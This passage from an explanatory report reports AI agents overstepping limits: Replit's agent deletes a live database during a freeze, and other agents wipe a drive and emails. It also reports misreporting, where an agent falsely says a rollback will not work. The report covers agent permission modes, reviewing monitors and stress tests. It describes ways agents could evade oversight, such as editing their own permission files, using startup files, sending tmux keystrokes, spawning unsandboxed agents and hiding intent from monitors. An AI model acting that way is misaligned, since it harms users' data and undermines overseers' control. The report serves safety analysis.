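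When the results came out, Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

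In April 2026, Ji and colleagues, from universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, published an independent test using requests that left some room for interpretation. Their 128 prompts asked the agent to delete old git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each prompt had a fixed list of authorised targets, and the environment also contained similar targets that the agent had to leave alone. For example, an agent asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" might also find someone else's job with a similar name.

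The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target the user hadn't authorised:

| Kind of action | Unauthorised actions | Allowed by auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the reviewing model | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the model reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| **All** | **142** | **115** | **81.0%** |

The model also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (31.9%), so it was sometimes too strict as well as too lenient. The share of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% in bypass mode to 32.8% in auto mode.

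Many of the unreviewed edits happened because the agent couldn't find the usual command, so it changed a file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary project edit. Anthropic exempts project edits because users can review them later through version control. Later review is reasonable for source code, but it offers less protection if changing a file immediately changes a live system. Most software projects probably contain fewer such files than this test did.

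The miss rate on reviewed actions is harder to attribute to the set-up. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewing model treats commands affecting many targets as risky but doesn't check whether a single target belongs to the user. A command that deletes a colleague's branch looks much like one that deletes the user's own, and because Claude Code withholds tool results from the reviewing model, it often lacks the information to tell them apart.

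Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%. They placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. They also ran each prompt only once, with one agent model. Repeating the test might give a lower rate, because the rules Anthropic published in November specifically block changes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond the resource the user named.

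### Reviewing what a command does

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, focus on harm that doesn't appear in the text of a command. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This command runs instructions stored in a project file. Depending on the project, those instructions might delete only the old build files or the source code as well.

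The researchers, at Singapore Management University, built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Caper saves a copy of the container in which the agent is working and cuts off network access.
2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. A reviewing model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
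4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

It was tested on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a project tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

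| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper running inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked the same share of the safe versions. It couldn't tell the two versions apart because they differ only in code it doesn't receive.

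Making the reviewer stricter didn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's model the whole conversation but no report of effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When they had a model read the project's files and predict what each command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Only the report of what had happened reduced both kinds of error. Letting a reviewing model read scripts, as Cursor does, might therefore catch more harm without reducing false alarms, although Wu and colleagues didn't test Cursor.

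To compare the designs on equal terms, the researchers ran auto mode's reviewing step on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The researchers also have an interest in the result, since they built Caper and designed one of the two benchmarks around the problem it solves. Caper still did better on SABER, which others created, under both the original scoring rules and the team's corrected ones.

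A trial run works only if the command's effects can be undone. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or reverse a change to a live database, so it has to keep the network off during the trial. A malicious program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ends. Wu and colleagues left Codex out because its model reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and most of the harm in their tests would happen inside the sandbox.

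### Better than an inattentive user, worse than a careful one?

The case for reviewing models is strongest when users would otherwise barely read the prompts. Most of the 1,053 testers in one study barely read them, and auto mode outperformed the testers. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed some of the dangerous commands in that study.

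A careful user could sometimes do better than the model, because users often know things it doesn't, such as which jobs are theirs. On requests like those in the stress test, a user who checked each target could probably beat a model that caught only 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, though nobody appears to have compared the two. To match auto mode's March result on overeager actions, however, a person would have to catch 83% of them, and the evidence on how people answer prompts suggests that few would manage this over a long session.

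The number of harmful actions that get through also depends on how much work the agent does. Suppose an agent attempts 10 overeager actions a month and a user in manual mode catches half of them, so five get through. If the user switches to auto mode and the model catches 83%, fewer than two get through, provided the agent does the same amount of work. If the user then gives the agent four times as much work, almost seven get through, even though each action is safer on average. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. That increase alone is far too small to cancel the benefit in this example, but pull request counts don't capture longer tasks or work that never becomes a pull request.

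Users can share approvals with the model. In auto mode, an ask rule can send selected commands, such as those that deploy to a live system, to the user while the model reviews the rest. The user may then see few enough prompts to read them properly.

### A model that hides its intent

Reviewing models offer much weaker protection against an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review shouldn't be relied on to stop a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goal. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

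Anthropic argues, more optimistically, that auto mode can block a harmful action even if the agent hides its reasons, because the reviewing model judges the agent's actions and ignores its explanations. That should work for openly destructive actions, such as a force push nobody asked for. It wouldn't help if the agent hid a security flaw in an ordinary code edit, because auto mode doesn't review most project edits.

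Both companies also suggest monitoring the agent's written reasoning, which might reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action, but only if the agent writes that intention down. A scheming agent could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look routine. Wu and colleagues note that neither of their benchmarks included an attacker who did this. Most of the unauthorised actions in the stress test got through even though the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

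## How vendors have changed the default settings

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode instead of manual mode on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans for individuals and its Team plan for organisations. People on these plans who had never chosen a mode used to answer most prompts themselves, but now a reviewing model decides for them.

Other vendors have added similar modes without making them the default. Microsoft, for example, has made one available to everyone in VS Code but leaves each user to select it.

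### Changes during 2026

| Date in 2026 | Product | Change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Claude Code | Auto mode arrives on the Team plan as a research preview | Option added |
| March to early April | VS Code | Users can choose a permission level for each session, including a preview of Autopilot | Option added |
| April 16 | Claude Code | Auto mode reaches Max subscribers and no longer needs a launch flag | Option extended |
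| May | Cursor | Auto-review arrives, and "Ask Every Time" is deprecated | Option added, another deprecated |
| May 18–22 | Claude Code | Auto mode reaches the Pro plan | Option extended |
| June 1–5 | Claude Code | Auto mode reaches customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services | Option extended |
| July 10 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes generally available | Option extended |
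| August 14 | Claude Code | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team start in auto mode | **New default** |
| August 20 | Codex | The `untrusted` approval policy is retired | Option removed |
| After September 18 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on every plan | **New default** |
| October 21 | Claude Science | Auto mode is on wherever it is available | **New default** |
| Late October | Most Claude apps | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team start in auto mode | **New default**, as announced |

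When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it called Claude Code's manual default "purposefully conservative". Developers had to turn auto mode on with a launch flag, and it was off by default in the desktop app. On Team plans, an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

Anthropic removed these barriers gradually. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it dropped the launch flag in April. It made auto mode available on the Pro plan in May and extended it in June to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, where customers had to set a variable to use it. Auto mode became generally available on July 10, five weeks before it became the default. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on August 14 that the new default had taken effect.

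There is less evidence for the most recent changes. Anthropic said on August 7 that it planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise and API customers in the coming month, but its documentation still listed manual mode as their starting mode in September. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, written on November 23, Ganglani (2026) cites later Anthropic documentation as showing that auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. The change came later than Anthropic had planned, since its *Claude Code changelog* dates the earlier version 2.1.277 to September 18.

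The date for the Claude apps comes from Anthropic's October 22 announcement that the new default would roll out "next week". Between October 21 and November 30, Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for the change. A separate entry from Anthropic (2026) confirms the new default in Claude Science, an app that can run code and use connected services.

### Options that other vendors left unselected

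VS Code has offered more autonomous modes since the spring. GitHub (2026) announced three permission levels for each session: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. By November, the levels were Manual, Assisted and Allow all, and Autopilot had become an agent mode. According to Microsoft, new Copilot sessions other than worktree sessions still started in Manual unless a user or organisation had chosen another default.

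Cursor introduced Auto-review in version 3.6 as a mode users could choose in settings. Cursor recommends it for most people but didn't call it the default in the release announcement.

OpenAI has changed Codex's presets but has not made a reviewing model the standard choice. In VS Code, the "Default Permissions" preset sends approval requests to the user. In August, OpenAI retired `untrusted`, one of the strictest approval policies, which shows that a vendor can move users towards autonomy by removing options as well as by changing defaults.

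Since version 2.1.207 of Claude Code, customers using Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services have been able to switch to auto mode with the usual keyboard shortcut. But in September, their sessions still started in manual mode unless they or their organisation had chosen otherwise.

### What determines the starting mode

When a user opens a new session in a terminal, Claude Code looks for a starting mode in this order, according to Anthropic:

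1. a permission mode chosen with a launch flag;
2. a default saved in a settings file;
3. Claude Code's built-in default.

Anthropic's change in August affected only the default mode, which Claude Code uses when a developer hasn't chosen one. Developers with no saved preference moved to auto mode, while those who always launched Claude Code with a flag for manual mode stayed in manual mode.

The built-in default also depended on how the person ran Claude Code. In September, a developer on the Pro plan got auto mode in an ordinary terminal session but manual mode in an automated job started with `claude -p`. Claude Code also downloads settings called feature flags from Anthropic, and it starts in manual mode if it can't get them. Anthropic can also temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers. Two sessions on the same computer could therefore start in different modes even if the user hadn't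 changed any settings.

Users can leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab once, but in the terminal this affects only the current session. To start every session in manual mode, terminal users have to save that preference in a settings file or use a launch flag. The VS Code extension remembers the last mode the user picked if it was manual, edits-allowed or auto, and the desktop app remembers the choice for each folder.

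### Notices and offers to switch

Claude Code shows users a notice about the new default the first time it starts one of their sessions in auto mode. In the terminal, the notice appears once at the top of the session, where a user could easily miss it. In the VS Code extension, it stays on screen for new conversations until the user dismisses it.

Anthropic (2026) promised that people who had already chosen another default would keep it unless they accepted a one-time prompt to switch. This protects existing preferences, provided people answer the prompt deliberately. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix for a bug that made the prompt appear in unattended sessions, "where a stray keypress could accept it unread".

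Claude Code later added a similar offer to individual approval prompts. In manual and edits-allowed modes, a prompt for a shell command can include "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it approves the command and changes the mode for the rest of the session. A user who chooses this option when the agent asks to run `npm test` also lets a model review later commands, including those unrelated to testing.

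Users see the offer while a prompt is holding up their work, when having fewer prompts is especially appealing. It could also help someone who was about to save a broad allow rule or switch to bypass mode. Claude Code omits the offer when a saved ask rule caused the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many people accept the offer or which mode they would otherwise have used.

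Approving a plan can also change the mode. The approval menu normally lists the answer that switches the session to auto mode before the option to approve each edit manually. In sessions launched with bypass mode enabled, the first answer switches to bypass mode instead and includes the words "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capitals. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but someone who has thought hard about whether a plan is right may think less about how closely to supervise the work.

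The `/doctor` command, which checks a user's Claude Code setup, also suggests making auto mode the default. Users may take a suggestion from a diagnostic tool as a sign that their setup has a problem, even if they chose manual mode on purpose.

### Warnings and flag names

Products generally show a warning before a user removes prompts for the first time. In VS Code, users have to confirm a warning the first time they select Assisted, Allow all or Autopilot. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session with bypass mode enabled, a warning asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code exits if they decline; if they accept, it saves the answer and doesn't ask again.

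VS Code requires confirmation before a person first uses Assisted, a mode in which a model reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a reviewing model, but Claude Code switches to it without a confirmation step.

A one-time warning can't remind users of the risk months later, when they may be working on something more important. A flag's name can, because someone who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` sees the word "dangerously" each time. VS Code's `/yolo` command, by contrast, makes a similar choice sound like a joke. Even the reminder in the flag's name is avoidable, since `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` does the same thing without the word, and programmers can save either command under a short name.

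These names don't deter everyone, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode by August. But that figure doesn't measure how many people the wording put off. To measure that, a vendor would have to show similar users different wording and compare how many turned on bypass mode.

### What organisations can control

An organisation can set Claude Code's starting mode, or prevent people from using a mode at all. These do different things:

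| Managed setting | Effect | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|
| `defaultMode` | Sets the starting mode for terminal sessions | Choose another permitted mode during the session or with a launch flag |
| `disableAutoMode` | Removes auto mode | Use bypass mode, unless the organisation blocks it too |
| `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Removes bypass mode | Use auto mode, unless the organisation blocks it too |

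An organisation that distrusts the reviewing model could make matters worse by disabling only auto mode. Developers tired of manual prompts could still choose bypass mode, which has no reviewing model. To keep people in manual or similarly strict modes, the organisation needs to block both auto and bypass modes.

Before Claude Code version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed there until it ended, even if an administrator disabled the mode. Claude Code now moves the session back to manual when the new setting arrives, which matters for an agent that might otherwise run overnight.

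Organisations can set similar limits for Copilot. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes a setting that stops Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code from skipping approval prompts automatically. In VS Code, blocked levels remain visible in the menu, but users can't select them. If an organisation only sets a default, users can still choose any other level it allows. When an organisation applies Copilot's managed settings, VS Code also disables its Claude and Codex agents, so users can't avoid the restriction by switching to them.

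Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers in August to give administrators more time to review the change, and promised to notify them before changing the default. Administrators could also make the switch early. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through managed settings.

In March, Team administrators had to approve auto mode before anyone could use it. By August, new sessions started in auto mode unless administrators disabled it or set another default.

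### The safety argument

Anthropic's main safety argument is that many people approve prompts out of habit, so a reviewing model can protect them better than manual approval does. In its study of paid testers, the model caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic also reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

A default has to suit people who never change it, so it is reasonable to compare a new default with how those people usually behave. The change probably protects inattentive users and people with broad allow rules, but careful reviewers could lose protection unless they switch back to the old setting.

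The new default also doesn't affect some of the people who might gain most from auto mode, which Anthropic presented in March as a safer alternative to `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. That flag overrides the built-in default, so people who kept launching Claude Code with it still got bypass mode. The August change mainly moved people who had been starting in manual mode.

Anthropic also changed its advice on isolation. In March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments because the reviewing model could still allow risky actions. By September, its documentation did not require isolation and described a sandbox or container as extra protection. Anthropic had since improved the reviewing model, but people who kept the new default would now normally run auto mode on their own computers.

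Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewing model is useful. The figure is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, because many of those blocks could be mistakes. If the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, as in Anthropic's earlier test, and its mistakes were independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would include at least one mistaken block.

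Anthropic's published evidence also applies more to Claude Code than to its other apps. Anthropic noted when it announced the October rollout that the data in its August article were specific to Claude Code. Using an assistant to handle email carries different risks, and a model that catches `rm -rf` won't necessarily recognise a message sent to the wrong client.

### Longer tasks and the 25% figure

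Auto mode also lets people leave an agent working for longer. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight without stopping for permission prompts and return proposed code changes by morning.

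Anthropic's figure of about 25% more pull requests comes from Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode before it became the default. Anthropic doesn't say whom it compared them with.

Suppose developers who like to work quickly complete 10 pull requests a month, while others complete eight. If the faster group adopts auto mode and nobody's output changes, auto mode users will still complete 25% more. If Anthropic instead compared the same people before and after they adopted it, better models or a different mix of work could explain the increase. The number also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes, so people could be dividing the same work into more pull requests.

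Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning new users a starting mode and comparing everyone in each group, including people who switched modes. A weaker test could use the staggered rollout. Team users got the new default at least five weeks before Enterprise users, so Anthropic could compare how each group's output changed during that time, though differences between the organisations could still affect the result.

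### Commercial interest and deliberate choice

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions. API customers generally pay more as their agents do more work, and Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude Opus 5 running for hours. On fixed-price plans, longer sessions can increase Anthropic's costs, although they may also lead some users to buy larger plans. On August 7, Anthropic stopped counting the reviewing model's calls towards Pro, Max and Team users' limits, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode. Anthropic's commercial interest makes independent tests of its safety findings more valuable, though it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

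Because auto mode is now the default, using it no longer shows that someone decided to trust it. Vonk had switched to auto mode by June, knowing what it did and accepting the consequences, but objects in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". The change could affect how courts or employers judge a user's responsibility for what the agent does.

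Manual mode was also a default that many people probably never chose, but its prompts regularly let them notice what the agent was doing and reconsider how much to allow. In auto mode, a user who misses the first notice may see no prompt until something goes wrong or the model blocks several actions.

Ganglani describes the later extension to every plan as a quiet change that may have loosened teams' safety without anyone approving it. That criticism applies less to the August change, which Anthropic announced a week in advance and accompanied with notices in the product. Still, Anthropic would have preserved more of the deliberate decision that Vonk describes if it had required people to choose between manual and auto mode when they first used Claude Code, though this would have added one more dialog.

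## Keeping agents from changing their own permissions

Coding agents are built to edit files, and many of their own limits are stored in files. Claude Code keeps its permission rules, its default mode and the user's sandbox choice in plain-text JSON files. Anthropic says that Claude Code watches these files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to permissions. An agent that could freely add an allow rule for `git push` might therefore be able to push in the same session without asking the user.

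An agent could loosen its limits by mistake, for instance by deleting a deny rule while tidying up duplicate settings. An overeager agent might add an allow rule because permission prompts keep delaying a task. A prompt injection could lead it to make the same edit. In each case, later actions would look as if the user had approved them.

An agent can get around its permissions without changing its settings, by adding a line to a startup file such as `.bashrc`. Each new terminal window normally runs the commands in that file, so the added line runs with the user's full access, outside both the harness and the sandbox.

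### Protected files and read-only folders

Claude Code has a built-in list of protected paths. It includes the `.claude` settings folders, git's own records, terminal startup files, and `.mcp.json`, which lists outside servers for the agent to use. Anthropic's documentation from September 2026 explains what happens in each mode when the agent tries to change one:

| Mode | Result |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | Claude Code asks the user |
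| `plan` | A reviewing model or the user decides, unless bypass mode is available in the session |
| `auto` | A reviewing model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass | The change goes through |

A saved allow rule for editing `.claude` doesn't skip this check, but the prompt can include an option to allow all edits in that folder for the rest of the session. A user who chooses this option to let the agent fix one custom command may also be letting it rewrite its permission rules. In September, the option was described as letting Claude "edit its own settings". By November, the description mentioned only files in the folder, which makes the risk harder to see.

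The list also covers mods, which are extensions that can approve tool calls. Claude can write mods for the user, and Claude Code reloads some of them when their files change. Without this protection, an agent could write a mod that approved the agent's own requests.

Codex relies on the operating system instead. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, the default sandbox lets commands write to the project but keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` and their contents read-only. `.codex` and `.agents` are protected if they already exist as folders, so it is unclear whether an agent could create one in a project that has none. The agent can still ask to run a command outside the sandbox. If a reviewing model handles that request, its policy requires it to look for "persistent security weakening", which would cover a lasting change to the agent's limits.

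A read-only folder is harder to get around than a check on each tool call. Claude Code can identify the target file when the agent uses an editing tool or redirects a command's output into a file. But as with deny rules, the check probably misses files that a Python script opens itself. A user who has allowed all Python commands might therefore get no prompt before a script changes the settings.

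Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can confine the whole agent, narrows the gap. By default, it blocks changes to git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically), `.mcp.json`, terminal startup files and the project's custom commands and agents. Anthropic says that on macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it also covers repositories created during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths at launch, so it may miss some repositories created later.

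### A downloaded project with its own settings

A project can come with its own settings file. Suppose a user has saved manual mode as the default in their own settings, then downloads a project whose `.claude/settings.json` sets a different default and opens it in a terminal without choosing a mode at launch.

When the same setting appears in several places, Claude Code normally uses the first value it finds in this order:

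1. the organisation's managed settings;
2. settings given at launch;
3. the user's local settings for the project;
4. the project's shared settings;
5. the user's own settings for all projects.

The project's file therefore outranks the user's general preference. That suits a team that wants everyone to work the same way, but it also gives a stranger's project some control over the user's session. Anthropic makes exceptions for the two most autonomous modes:

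| Default in the project's file | Mode in which the session starts |
|---|---|
| None | Manual |
| `bypassPermissions` | Manual |
| `auto` | Auto, as the built-in default since version 2.1.283 |
| `acceptEdits` | `acceptEdits` |

If a project's file specifies bypass mode, Claude Code ignores it and starts in manual mode. Claude Code also ignores the file if it specifies auto mode, but then uses its built-in default instead of the user's saved preference. That default is now auto mode, so the user gets auto mode anyway. Starting Claude Code with `--permission-mode default` avoids this.

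The exceptions don't cover `acceptEdits`. A downloaded project can still start a session in which the agent edits and deletes project files without asking.

Claude Code ignores bypass mode in project settings files, which also prevents the agent from turning it on there. If the agent wrote `bypassPermissions` into the project's settings, the next session would still start in manual mode. Anthropic made this change in version 2.1.257, and earlier versions accepted the value from any settings file. The user's own settings file can still turn on bypass mode, so it needs the separate protection against edits.

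Some other settings also have no effect when they come from a project. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, auto mode doesn't read custom review rules from a project's shared settings, so a project can't use that file to tell the reviewing model to permit force pushes. VS Code similarly applies the user's own command approvals to local Copilot sessions but doesn't copy over approvals from a project's workspace settings, according to Microsoft.

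Claude Code combines the rules from every settings file, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other, regardless of the usual order of precedence. If the user has denied `git push`, an allow rule in the project's settings has no effect. To remove the block, the agent would have to delete the user's rule from a protected file.

### Waiting until the user trusts the project

A project's other allow rules could still do harm, so Claude Code does not apply them until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder. The dialog lists the rules and any extra folders the project would let the agent use. Ask and deny rules apply immediately because they only restrict the agent.

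Claude Code normally applies the local settings file without waiting for the user to trust the project, since the user created the file. If git is tracking the file, it may have come with the download, so Claude Code treats it as part of the project and waits for trust before applying it.

Accepting the dialog requires some judgement because the list may include a rule as broad as `python3 *`. Trust also covers the whole repository, not just the rules shown, so an allow rule that a colleague adds later would presumably apply without a new dialog.

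Automated runs started with `claude -p` never show the trust dialog. Claude Code skips the project's allow rules unless someone has already trusted that exact folder, but the project's hooks can still run. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points, and some can approve tool calls. To stop them, the user has to disable hooks at launch or tell Claude Code not to load the project's settings, because the project's file can turn hooks back on if the user has only disabled them in their own settings.

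Codex can start in read-only mode and stay in it until the user marks the folder as trusted. It also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo.

### Pressing the buttons or starting another agent

Users change modes through controls that the harness reads, not by asking the model. But some programmers run Claude Code inside tmux, a terminal manager that can send keystrokes to any window it controls. An agent running there could use a tmux command to send Shift+Tab to its own window and change its permission mode.

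In manual mode, the user would normally get a prompt before that command ran. In auto mode, under the default review rules, the reviewing model should block it as an attempt by Claude to change its own permissions or oversight. The damage is also limited because nobody can enter bypass mode in a session that started without it enabled.

An agent could get around its own permission mode by starting a second agent with fewer limits. Auto mode's rules forbid launching an agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox, such as one started with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The ban also covers other companies' agents. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores any permission mode set in a subagent's definition, so a subagent can't have a looser mode than the agent that started it.

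Another rule blocks changes to Claude Code's saved conversation records. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but the reviewing model looks for permission in the user's messages, and a forged message could look like consent.

These rules work only if the action reaches the reviewing model and the model applies them correctly. In Claude Code, a saved allow rule like the one OpenAI's researchers found for `codex exec --yolo` could let the agent start an unsupervised copy of Codex without review.

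### What an agent can change in bypass mode

In bypass mode, the agent can write to protected paths without asking. Its changes can outlast the session, even if the user expects the mode to end with it. The agent could add a broad allow rule to the user's settings, which would still apply when the user returned to manual mode. It could also make bypass mode the default for later sessions.

Running the agent in a disposable container keeps it from changing the user's real settings, provided the container doesn't share the folder that holds them. Claude Code's `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting also stops its editing tools from changing settings files in any mode. The setting doesn't apply to shell commands, so in bypass mode the agent could still change those files with a script.

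Codex has the same weakness. Full access removes the sandbox, and the sandbox is what keeps its configuration folders read-only.

Managed settings are harder for an agent to change. On Linux, for example, they can be stored in `/etc/claude-code`, a system folder that ordinary accounts usually can't edit. An organisation can also deliver them from Anthropic's servers. Claude Code keeps a local copy, but Anthropic says any edit to it lasts only until the next successful download.

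Claude Code generally defaults to the stricter option when a managed setting is damaged. If it can't read the value of the setting that disables bypass mode, it keeps bypass mode off. If it can't read a list of deny rules, it doesn't apply the allow rules that came with them. If the managed settings file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start. A missing file doesn't cause an error, though, so deleting the file can remove the policy.

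An agent usually has its user's access, so managed settings protect much less on a computer where the user is an administrator. Companies can have their device-management software restore the settings file on a schedule. In WSL, Windows' Linux system, users can write to the `/etc/claude-code` folder even if they aren't administrators of the computer. Managed settings for Claude Code don't apply to other agents on the same machine.

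Developers can still add their own allow rules alongside the organisation's, and so could an agent that gained access to their settings. To prevent this, the organisation must turn on another setting that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the managed ones.

### Written instructions and enforced rules

Many developers also write limits such as "Never run `npm publish`" in `CLAUDE.md`, the project instructions file. Like a boundary typed in chat, these limits work only if the model follows them, while a deny rule doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

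Few of the security rules written in `CLAUDE.md` files have an enforced equivalent in Claude Code. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample to see whether Claude Code had a built-in control for each rule. Under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under looser standards, about 14% to 17% did.

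An instruction's wording gives little sign of whether a permission rule can enforce it. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run `rails credentials`" by blocking that command. Permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can check commands and file locations but can't detect a secret inside a file. They also can't express a condition such as "run `npm publish` only when cutting a release".

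Yan's search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. The study also checked whether a control existed, not whether anyone had turned it on. A rule with no matching built-in control may still be enforced elsewhere, for example by a scanner that rejects commits containing passwords.

Instructions can still greatly affect what an agent does. Yan cites an earlier result where removing one sentence about the task's scope raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Instructions can also set limits that can't be written as command patterns, but a prompt injection may persuade the agent to ignore them.

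The agent may also be able to edit the instructions in `CLAUDE.md`. This file usually sits at the top of the project, where Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include it, so in `acceptEdits` and auto modes the agent can change it like any ordinary project file. Auto mode's reviewing model reads the same file, so a careless edit could weaken the guidance for both the agent and the reviewer. A user who wants to approve these edits first can add an ask rule for `CLAUDE.md`.

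## Harm in sessions without human approval

In four well-documented incidents, an AI agent destroyed data its user wanted to keep. Only one of the users is known to have turned off approval prompts. Two of the others had told the agent in writing not to act without permission.

| Incident | Approval setting | What the user had asked for | What the agent deleted | What the user got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
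| Replit, July 2025 | Not established | No changes without permission | A live company database | The data, through a rollback |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking | Clear a project's cache | The contents of the D: drive | Little from the drive, but most files had copies elsewhere |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Not established | Suggest emails to archive or delete, then wait | More than 200 emails | Not established |
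| Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026 | Not established | A routine task in a test environment | A live database and its backups | Apparently all the data, three days later |

### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", according to Tom's Hardware. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, The Register reports in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

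It isn't clear what approval setting, if any, was active. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was developing a "planning-only" mode, according to Fortune (2025). That suggests the freeze was only an instruction to the model, with no setting to enforce it.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. It did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reverses database changes, according to The Stack. Users therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to tell them what they can recover.

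Masad offered Lemkin a refund, and Replit began separating test databases from live ones (SFist, 2025). This separation protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

### The drive deletion in Google Antigravity

Antigravity is Google's code editor for working with agents. A photographer and graphic designer known as Tassos M was using it to build an app for rating and sorting photos, according to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025). Windows Central reports that the app's server needed a restart, which required clearing its cache first.

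On November 27, 2025, Antigravity's agent reportedly ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*. This command deletes everything on the D: drive, and its `/q` option turns off the Windows confirmation prompt. The user, Tassos, had chosen Turbo mode, so Antigravity didn't show a confirmation prompt either. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, but Tassos had backed up most of them on another drive, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

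An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the deletion to a bug in how the software handled quotation marks in a file path. If the agent's command named the right folder and a later step shortened the path to `d:\`, a prompt could also have shown the right folder. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project would have limited the damage to that project.

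### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used a personal agent called OpenClaw to sort email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox.

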